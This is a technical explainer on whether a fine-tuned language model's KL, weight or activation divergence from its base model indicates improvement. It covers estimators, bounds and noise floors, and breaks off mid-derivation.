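# Is Divergence from a Base Model Ever Evidence That Fine-Tuning Improved It?

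## What it takes for a change to count as evidence of improvement

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. They then usually train it further on far less data, for example so that it follows instructions or writes better software. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before it is called the base model. Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, and the size of that change is the fine-tuned model's divergence from its base. Researchers can measure divergence without knowing whether the change improved the model.

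Divergence can be evidence that fine-tuning improved a model, but only if it is more common among fine-tunes that improved than among those that didn't. That depends on where the divergence lies, what the training optimised, and how much change the observed gain required. A single divergence figure for the whole model is weak evidence of improvement on its own, and a very large figure more often indicates a fault.

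### A model before and after

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. One is Llama 3.1 405B Base, which Meta had only pretrained. The other is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning the Llama model. The base model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a page of trivia might. Tülu names Bush in a complete sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

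Both texts name the right president but have little in common after that. Someone who grades only the name would see no improvement despite the large change, while someone who grades whether the reply answers the question and then ends would see a clear improvement.

Developers produce such a change in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Researchers in this area often call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

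Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. The penalty reduces the reward as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the base. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes KL as the optimisation distance "spent". In early work on language models, a controller strengthened the penalty when drift exceeded a target and weakened it when drift fell short. Some 2026 recipes, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models, have no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning can also include one. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which a coefficient controls the penalty's strength, and a coefficient of zero gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

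How far a fine-tuned model diverges from its base model depends partly on a setting the developer chooses, so two teams with the same data and reward can end up with different amounts of divergence.

### Which model is the base

"Base model" has two meanings. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) reserves the term for models that have only been pretrained. The *Model Cards* documentation from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, uses it more loosely for whatever model someone fine-tuned, adapted or compressed, and its example is zephyr-7b-beta, which is already a chat assistant. A before-and-after comparison needs the looser meaning, the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study.

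The choice of base model affects what the distance measures. Suppose a team trains a chat assistant on code. Its distance from the original assistant reflects the code training. Its distance from the assistant's pretrained ancestor also includes the changes that turned the ancestor into an assistant, such as the chat format, the tone and the habit of declining some requests. That second distance could be large even if the code training had no effect.

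Chan and colleagues argue that a pretrained model produces likely text, which is correct only incidentally. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a model continuing text in that style may do the same. A higher score after fine-tuning may therefore show that the model now answers questions instead of continuing documents. That helps users, but it is not necessarily an improvement in reasoning.

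Even the strict meaning of "base model" is becoming less clear. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate phase of training that often includes data in instruction format, so a model can see instructions before fine-tuning starts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama may have been trained on other models' outputs, and treats the older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. Developers fine-tune both base and instruction-trained models. *Intern-S1* (2025) compared the two as starting points for a scientific model and found similar results on most tasks, with a slight advantage for the instruction-trained one.

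### Improvement has a direction

A claim that a model improved is incomplete unless it specifies the measure and the prompts, because changing either can reverse the verdict. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's accuracy as its expected score over a probability distribution of inputs. Improvement is likewise a gain on a stated measure over a stated population of prompts.

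This reversal happens in practice. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested public models fine-tuned to resolve software issues. The usual test of that skill is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. OpenHands LM 32B scores 30.2 points above its base on that benchmark. But it scores 33.4 points below its base at repairing a deliberately broken method in the Django web framework, even though Django supplies 46% of the benchmark's issues.

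Part of that fall may come from failures to follow the task's instructions, which Shibaev and colleagues observed in this model. They report no such failures in Skywork-SWE, which shows a milder version of the same pattern, gaining 31.0 points on SWE-bench and losing 5.6 on repair. They also ran six fine-tunes of their own, each on one of three Django tasks. All six improved on the task they were trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. Many of the differences are small and come from single runs, so the count is stronger evidence that the gains didn't carry over to other tasks than that fine-tuning generally made performance on them worse.

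Divergence has no such direction. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, whichever model is better. Kübler and colleagues make the gap easy to see with two quantities, which they apply to compressed models but which fit any before-and-after pair. The flip probability, *p*, is the share of test items on which one model is right and the other wrong. The degradation probability, *q*, is the share of those flips that go from right to wrong. The loss of accuracy is then

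$$\text{accuracy lost} = p\,(2q - 1).$$

Suppose 10% of a model's answers flip between right and wrong, roughly the usual rate reported for compressed models. If half of the flips are from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. It falls by four points if 70% are, and rises by four if 30% are. The number of flips limits the size of the gain or loss but doesn't determine its direction. Some flips don't come from a change to the model at all, because rounding errors can make the same model answer differently on different hardware.

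A more detailed description of the change doesn't show whether it is an improvement either. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two models over many prompts and describes in plain words how their responses differ. Someone still has to decide which differences are welcome.

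### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Divergence has no direction, but it can still be evidence of improvement, which does, just as a smoke detector can give evidence of a fire without measuring it. Whether a signal is evidence for a hypothesis depends on how often it appears when the hypothesis is true compared with how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. The ratio of those two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood as saying that data support one hypothesis over another whenever this ratio exceeds 1. Not everyone accepts the law as a general theory of evidence, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) argues against it. The dispute matters less where a team can count past successes and failures, because it can then calculate the frequencies from records.

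Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{improved}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{not improved}\mid\text{signal})} = \frac{P(\text{improved})}{P(\text{not improved})} \times \frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{improved})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{not improved})}$$

Suppose a team looks back over 100 fine-tunes and finds that 70 improved on the measure it cares about. Before the team knows anything else about a new run, it should put the probability of improvement at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3.

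Suppose that large overall divergence turned up in 60% of the good runs and 60% of the bad ones. Then 42 good runs and 18 bad runs would show it. Since 42 out of 60 is again 70%, seeing large divergence would tell the team nothing about whether a run is good.

Now suppose the team measures divergence only on prompts from the graded task, and finds a large value in 60% of good runs but only 20% of bad ones. (This could happen if training barely changed the model's behavior on the task in most of the bad runs.) Large divergence then occurs in 42 good runs and 6 bad ones, so 87.5% of the runs with large divergence are good. The table adds two more invented cases, and every case assumes that 70% of all runs are good.

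| What the team observes | Share of good runs | Share of bad runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large divergence overall | 60% | 60% | 1 | 70% |
| Large divergence on the graded task | 60% | 20% | 3 | 87.5% |
| No large divergence on the graded task | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | about 54% |
| Extreme divergence overall | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | about 19% |

The bottom row shows that more divergence isn't always better evidence. Lambert reports that practitioners watch KL during training and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A moderate value can favour improvement while an extreme one is strong evidence against it, so "the model moved a lot" is too vague to have a likelihood ratio.

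The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, and 70% may be too high. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, evaluated more than 2,000 publicly shared models from four families. A model picked at random scored 11 to 18 points below the best official release in its family. In the family built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best official release ranked about 30th of some 650, so roughly one model in twenty beat it. With a starting probability of 5% instead of 70%, the same likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability of improvement to only about 14%.

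That 5% isn't quite the right base rate for a careful team. The best official release is harder to beat than the model each fine-tune started from, and the tests cut answers short, at 50 tokens for multiple-choice questions, which would lower the scores of models trained to reason at length. The public pool also includes many broken uploads. But it contains large successes, including a rarely downloaded fine-tune in the Llama 3.1 8B family that scored 96.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 83.2% for the official model.

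How much divergence adds as evidence also depends on what the team already knows. If the team has graded both models on thousands of fresh prompts, the scores show whether fine-tuning improved the model on that measure, and divergence adds almost nothing. Divergence is more useful when the team has no scores or has reason to doubt that they reflect the quality people want.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

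Someone who cites divergence as evidence of improvement might mean that divergence is necessary for improvement, that it is sufficient, that the two are correlated, or that the same training caused both. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is almost trivially true that fine-tuning can't improve a model without making it diverge from its base. If two models give identical probabilities to every response on the graded prompts, their expected scores on those prompts are identical, provided that the sampling settings and surrounding software stay the same. A reported gain with no divergence on those prompts therefore suggests a mistake in the testing. Inferring improvement from divergence is much weaker, because nearly every fine-tuned model diverges a little, including those that don't improve, so divergence alone has a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

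Divergence from a base model is not sufficient for improvement, because fine-tuning can make a model worse. SWE-agent-LM-7B, which Shibaev and colleagues also tested, scored 5.9% at writing Django methods, while its base model scored 52.9%.

The likelihood ratio depends on how divergence correlates with improvement, which only data from a population of runs can establish. Researchers treat this correlation as an open question. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures KL between base and trained models on 269 question-answer pairs, partly to learn whether large or small divergence goes with better performance. A correlation found with one training method may not hold for another. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights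 and move towards those that score well. The two methods reach similar accuracy, but after training on an arithmetic game called Countdown, the GRPO model had diverged more on Countdown prompts (0.376 against 0.206). After a further round of training on mathematics, the evolution-strategies model had diverged more on mathematics prompts (0.178 against 0.069). Ranking the two methods by divergence would give a different order at each stage, and neither order would be much of a guide to accuracy.

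A common cause is the easiest of the four to mistake for something stronger. Lambert shows a healthy reinforcement-learning run, with no KL penalty, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while KL rises and then fluctuates. Both start low and training changes both, so they would rise together for a while even if most of the KL came from more frequent bullet points and the higher reward came from better arithmetic. To show that a particular part of the divergence produced the gain, researchers have to undo that part, leave the rest in place, and test the model again.

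## How distance from the base model is measured

Researchers can measure how far a fine-tuned model has diverged from its base model by comparing the two models' weights, their activations (the values each layer computes as the model reads a text), or the probabilities they give to responses. These measures can rank the same fine-tunes differently.

### Forward and reverse KL

For a prompt *x*, the two directions of KL divergence are sums over every possible response *y*:

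$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}})=\sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\sum_y p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. If one model gives a response twice the probability the other does, the log-ratio is 0.69 nats. Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the base model's responses, so it is large when the fine-tuned model almost never gives responses that the base model often gives. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's responses, so it is large when the fine-tuned model often gives responses that the base model almost never gives.

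Suppose a question has three possible answers, and two fine-tunes of the same base change their probabilities as follows.

| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | – |
| Fine-tune A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tune B | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Fine-tune A rarely gives an answer that the base model often gave, while fine-tune B often gives one that the base model rarely gave. By forward KL, A has moved more than twice as far from the base as B, but by reverse KL, B has moved farther. Neither measure depends on which answer is correct. If answer 1 is correct, A has raised accuracy from 50% to 98%, but if answer 2 is correct, A has cut accuracy from 49% to 1%.

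A language model writes one token at a time, so the KL for a whole response is a sum over its tokens. For the reverse direction,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{tuned}}}\Big[\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text before token *i*. Many papers divide by the number of tokens and report an average. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), for example, averages forward KL over the token positions of question–answer pairs. Per-token and per-response figures are easy to mix up. A per-token KL of 0.1 looks small beside a per-response KL of 7, but over a 1,000-token response it adds up to 100 nats.

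### Whose outputs, and which prompts

Researchers can measure KL on text that leaves out what training changed. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The "drilled" copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" copy on 4,480 solutions once each. The reasoning block is the part of a response where the model works before answering. When Sheikh opens this block for them, the base model and both copies solve about 95% of the test problems.

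Sheikh estimated forward KL on solutions that the base model had written with the block already open. The drilled model's forward KL was 0.111 nats per token, so tokens lost about 10% of their probability on average. Its accuracy had not changed, and 63% of the divergence came from positions where it kept the base model's most likely token and only raised that token's probability. The once-trained model's forward KL was almost zero.

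But the once-trained model had changed too. When generating freely, it opens the reasoning block in 100% of its answers, while the base does so in 39%. Sheikh's measurement starts after the point where the block would open, so it excludes this difference. The difference alone makes the reverse KL at least log(1/0.39), or about 0.94 nats per response.

The choice of text can even reverse the direction of the measured change. When Sheikh trained the drilled model further, on everyday instructions, two updates made its own earlier solutions 0.067 nats per token less likely. Over the same stage of training, the base model's solutions became slightly more likely, as the model moved away from its earlier state and a little closer to the base model.

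The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), a method for passing on what a fine-tuned model has learned, relies on forward KL being small on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Average divergence therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If a mathematics fine-tune diverges by 2 nats on mathematics prompts and 0.02 on everything else, a test set that is half mathematics gives an average of 1.01 nats, and one that is a tenth mathematics gives 0.22. Some measurements also cover only part of a response. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), for example, compares only the first token each model predicts, which may be enough for a short factual completion but misses any later differences.

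### Estimating KL from samples

Researchers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from a sample. For reverse KL, they draw responses from the fine-tuned model and average the log-ratios. This estimator, usually called K1, is correct on average, but individual log-ratios can be negative, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true value is never negative.

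In 2020 John Schulman proposed an alternative, K3, that avoids this. With $r = p_{\text{base}}/p_{\text{tuned}}$ for the sampled text,

$$K1=-\log r,\qquad K3=r-1-\log r.$$

K3 is never negative and, at least in theory, is also correct on average. It does poorly on text that the base model was likely to write but the fine-tuned model rarely writes, because *r* is huge there. In the example above, fine-tune A gives answer 2 in only 1% of samples, but that answer supplies 71% of K3's expected value. About 60% of batches of 50 samples won't contain it. In those batches, K3 comes out near 0.18 nats and K1 near 0.67, while the true value is 0.62.

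Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this problem in a real model. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 that already wrote film reviews to write positive ones, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. K1 gave an average reverse KL of 6.76 nats, and K3 gave 6.28. When each estimate used one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for K1 and 2.54 for K3. They attribute K3's low average to numerical instability and its spread to rare negative reviews, which the model was far more likely to write before this fine-tuning. The errors were worst on neutral and negative prompts, so an estimator can be reliable on one set of prompts and poor on another.

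Their own method keeps the sampled responses but computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each token. The resulting estimate can't be negative, and its standard deviation fell to 0.11. Exact formulas can still give wrong results in software. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines PyTorch's KL functions across 18 families of distributions and finds numerical errors, most of which produce no warning.

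### Errors in the KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty requires the gradient of KL, the direction in which to adjust the weights so that KL falls. An estimator that gives the correct KL on average can still give the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out the mistake of relying on such an estimator in several open-source projects and papers.

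Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how the choice of KL estimator and the way it is used affect reinforcement learning. A developer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises. The researchers compared both methods with each of two estimators while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics.

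| Estimator and place | Gradient of the penalty | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average, so only noise | Unstable at some penalty strengths |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased; acts like a forward-KL penalty | Stable |

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. This worked, but less well than putting K1 in the reward. For the Qwen model with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 64.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 64.7% on college biology, while K3 in the loss scored 61.3% and 52.5%.

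So a team that reports a reverse-KL penalty may have applied a different one, or none, and its coefficient is a poor guide to how far its model moved. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a third estimator, K2, has the opposite problem. K2 is half the squared log-ratio, and it has the correct gradient in the loss but the wrong value. For fine-tune A, it would give 0.30 nats instead of 0.62. A developer could sensibly train with K2 but shouldn't report its value as the divergence.

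### Total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\tfrac12\sum_y|p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)|$. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions. Fine-tunes A and B, whose order under KL depended on the direction, have total variations of 0.48 and 0.49.

This measure has a direct link to accuracy. If every response scores between 0 and 1, the expected score can't rise or fall by more than the total variation. Pinsker's inequality, which *Diffusion Meta-Prompting and Steering for Generalizable Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) uses for a similar bound, extends the link to KL:

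$$\text{total variation}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change in accuracy to 10 points in either direction. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it doesn't exclude any change in accuracy.

A change of style alone can pass that mark. Suppose a base model opens one reply in 1,000 with a greeting, and the fine-tuned model opens every reply with one. The reverse KL is at least 6.9 nats and the total variation at least 0.999, even if the answer after the greeting doesn't change. Total variation also can't exceed 1, so once two models' responses barely overlap, it can't distinguish a new greeting from a complete rewrite.

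Measuring divergence token by token reduces this problem because the greeting then affects only the first few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token. This measure is related to KL but symmetric, and it compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. The paper finds that the changes from reinforcement learning are concentrated in a small share of tokens.

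### Weights and activations

Weight distance can be computed without prompts or samples. The usual version takes the square root of the sum of squared weight changes and divides it by the same quantity for the original weights. But equal changes in weights can have very unequal effects. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights without changing the model's outputs.

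Sheikh's models show the opposite problem. The once-trained model's weights moved by 0.69%. Another copy, trained in the same way but on solutions that favoured the base model's most likely choices, moved by 0.61%, so its weights stayed slightly closer to the base. But on the base model's own solutions, this copy's outputs moved three-quarters as far as the drilled model's, while the once-trained model's outputs hardly moved.

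Activation distance depends on the chosen texts, as KL does, but it can also show where in the network a change occurred. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base and supervised versions of Mistral-7B and of the OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. One measure, centred kernel alignment, shows how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. In the largest model it stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The average activation shifted by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end, though activations are larger in the last layers of both models, which probably inflates the final shift. When Zhao and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning, the weights also changed most in the last layers.

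The adapter results suggest that the layers with the most divergence can be a poor place to look for the improvement. On grade-school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28% with a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) trained across all its layers, and 37.5% with the adapter in a single fifth of the layers, away from both ends. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adapting only the last fifth gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. Swapping blocks of layers between the base and supervised models gave weaker evidence, because it changed scores on a broad knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

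### The noise floor

The rounding errors that can flip a model's answers also shift its probabilities slightly from one run to the next. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, and *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists several points at which training software and the software that runs models differ in order or precision. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab attributes hosted models' inconsistent outputs mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which varies with server load.

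These differences create a noise floor, and a divergence below it is not evidence that training changed anything. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measures a divergence of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard text-generation engine and the training software. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 0.8 nats without any fine-tuning.

The floor is often higher for mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding error can change which ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports 0.0015 nats per token for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 0.0006 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the largest discrepancies to tokens that the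 two engines route differently.

Sheikh found that two independently created samplers of the same 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts base model differed by an average of 0.0030 nats per token. That figure averages absolute differences, whereas an estimate of KL keeps their signs. When Sheikh scored a second base sampler in the same way as the fine-tuned models, the positive and negative differences cancelled and the divergence was 0.0000. The once-trained model's divergence of 0.0009 could therefore reflect a real change, even though it is less than 0.0030. To find the right noise floor, a team has to compare two samplers of the base model using the same texts and averaging as for its fine-tuned models.

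Activation distance also has a noise floor. *QUADS* (2026) found that two engines running the same model at the same precision produced different activations from identical inputs, and that the differences were consistently larger in certain channels. Weight distance has no noise floor, since identical files differ by exactly zero.

### Flagging damage from output statistics alone

All these measures need access to a model's probabilities or its internals. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, propose a check that needs only text. It counts how often each token appears in a model's outputs, ranks the tokens from most to least common, and fits the curve

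$$f(r)=\frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

where *f* is the frequency of the token at rank *r*. The number *q* describes how flat the curve is among the commonest tokens, and *s* how steeply it falls after that. The curve fitted all six models they tested, with *q* ranging from 1.63 to 3.69, and repeated fits for a single model varied by only 0.03 to 0.10. They suggest fitting the curve to a base model and its fine-tune on the same prompts, and treating an unusual shift in *q* or *s* as a sign of possible damage, even when benchmark scores haven't moved.

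A shift well beyond the usual variation would show that the mix of tokens had changed, but not that the change was harmful. A fine-tune that writes more code or shorter answers, as its developer intended, could also shift the curve. The prompts also have to match closely, because subject matter moved the curve more than the choice of model did.

The absence of a shift is only weak evidence that fine-tuning did no damage. The curve depends on how common the tokens are, not which tokens they are, so a model that swapped "true" and "false" everywhere would produce exactly the same curve. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say that a related score of theirs can't detect faulty reasoning in ordinary vocabulary, and they list damage detection among the uses they have not validated. Until someone counts how often the shift appears in good and bad fine-tunes, its likelihood ratio is unknown, and a flag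 is a reason to test the model further.

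## How much a model must change in order to improve

A model can't improve without diverging from its base, and a small divergence allows only a small gain, at least when the score has a fixed range. For a task with right and wrong answers, a team can calculate the smallest divergence that would produce a given gain. A fine-tuned model can diverge far more than that, and the extra divergence is not evidence that it improved on the task.

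### Small changes allow only small gains

When every response earns a reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward can't rise by more than the total variation. It rises by exactly that much if every response that lost probability was worth 0 and every response that gained it was worth 1. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this gives

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\text{total variation}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

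For rewards between 0 and some other maximum, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the right-hand side by that maximum.

A divergence of 0.005 nats per response therefore allows a gain of at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 points. A gain of *g* needs at least 2*g*² nats, so doubling the gain quadruples the minimum. If a team measures 0.005 nats per response on its test prompts and reports a gain of 10 points, either something went wrong in the testing or the scores are noisy. The same limit holds for averages over many prompts, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. It holds for forward and reverse KL, so whichever is smaller gives the tighter limit.

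This check works better for short answers than for long ones. Over 1,000 tokens, the software mismatch described earlier comes to 0.8 nats, which is 160 times the divergence in this example. That is large enough to allow a gain of up to 63 points, although rounding errors are not expected to produce one.

### Rewards with no fixed maximum

Many reward models output a number with no upper limit, so the argument above doesn't apply to them. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, replaces the fixed range with a condition on how often the base model earns extreme rewards. A reward *r* is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, under the base model,

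$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\,e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}\le \tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2\quad\text{for every }\lambda,$$

where $\bar r$ is the base model's average reward. Roughly, extreme rewards are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The proof is short. A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, implies that for any positive λ,

$$\lambda\times\text{gain}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})+\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\,e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}.$$

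The sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ leaves a limit of KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2KL)/σ. At that value,

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A reward between 0 and 1 is always sub-Gaussian with σ = ½, which gives √(KL/2) again.

Under this limit, a divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats allow at most four. Mroueh points out that no training algorithm can exceed the limit, because σ describes only the base model's rewards. The limit can be reached if those rewards are exactly normally distributed. In that case, multiplying each response's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescaling raises the average reward by λσ² with a divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats, which meets the limit for every λ. For rewards with somewhat fatter tails, called sub-gamma, Mroueh adds a term proportional to KL, so large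 divergences allow larger gains than the square root alone would.

With still heavier tails, KL no longer limits the gain. Suppose the chance that a base model's response scores above *t* is $e^{-\sqrt t}$, which makes its average reward 2. A fine-tuned model behaves the same way, except that one in 1,000 of its replies scores above 10,000. Its reverse KL is only about 0.09 nats, but its average reward is about 10 higher. If instead one reply in 10,000 scores above a million, the reverse KL is about 0.10 nats and the average reward rises by about 100. Rarer and more extreme responses can make the gain arbitrarily large while the divergence stays near 0.1 nats and almost every reply stays the same.

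Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a policy can be no more useful than the base model if the extreme scores come from errors in the reward. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so their result is more a warning about future rewards than a description of those models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recover a finite limit by replacing KL with Rényi divergence of an order α above 1:

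$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha-1}}$$

This measure gives more weight to responses that have become vastly more likely. At order 2, the two models above have divergences of about 86 and 982 nats, even though their KL is almost the same. The limit on the gain is

$$\text{gain}\le C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,(D_\alpha+c)^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

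where *C* is the scale of the rewards, *c* is a constant that depends on α and θ, and θ describes the tails. A sub-Gaussian reward has θ = 2, and heavy tails have θ below 1. In the example θ is ½, so the limit grows with the square of the divergence.

The constants keep this limit above zero even when the two models are identical. The limit therefore rules out an unlimited gain, but it can't show that a small change in the model produced only a small gain. For a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler and stronger limit.

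### The cost of keeping the best of n responses

Best-of-*n* sampling is a useful yardstick because it improves responses by a known amount for a known divergence. A developer draws *n* responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The model's weights don't change, but the kept responses follow a new distribution, which, like any other policy, has a KL divergence from the base model.

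To calculate it, rank the base model's possible responses from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of *n* falls at rank *u* with density $f(u)=n u^{n-1}$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 f(u)\,\log f(u)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For *n* = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats per response.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one right and one wrong. However large *n* is, best-of-n can do no more than always give the right output, so its divergence from the model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when no two responses have the same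 reward and the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the *n*. Long texts with a finely graded reward come close to meeting these conditions.

A model can improve a lot while diverging little from its base. According to Beirami and colleagues, the best of *n* responses can beat a fresh response from the base model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. With *n* = 16, that limit is 94%, and the divergence is 1.84 nats. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gain is 1.77 standard deviations, close to the limit of 1.92 that the sub-Gaussian bound sets at this divergence. Reaching a divergence of 12 nats this way would require keeping the best of about 440,000 responses. Few fine-tunes improve a model by nearly as much as that would, so most of a 12-nat divergence must come from changes that don't raise the reward.

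### Needed and excess divergence

That division can be exact when every response is either right or wrong. Suppose the base model is right with probability *z* and the fine-tuned model with probability *a*. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the base model's distributions over its right and wrong responses, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the fine-tuned model's.

The base model gives a right response *y* with probability $z\,p^+(y)$, and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability $a\,q^+(y)$. The log-ratio of the two is

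$$\log\frac{a}{z}+\log\frac{q^+(y)}{p^+(y)}.$$

For a wrong response, 1 − *a* and 1 − *z* take the place of *a* and *z*. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's responses gives the reverse KL:

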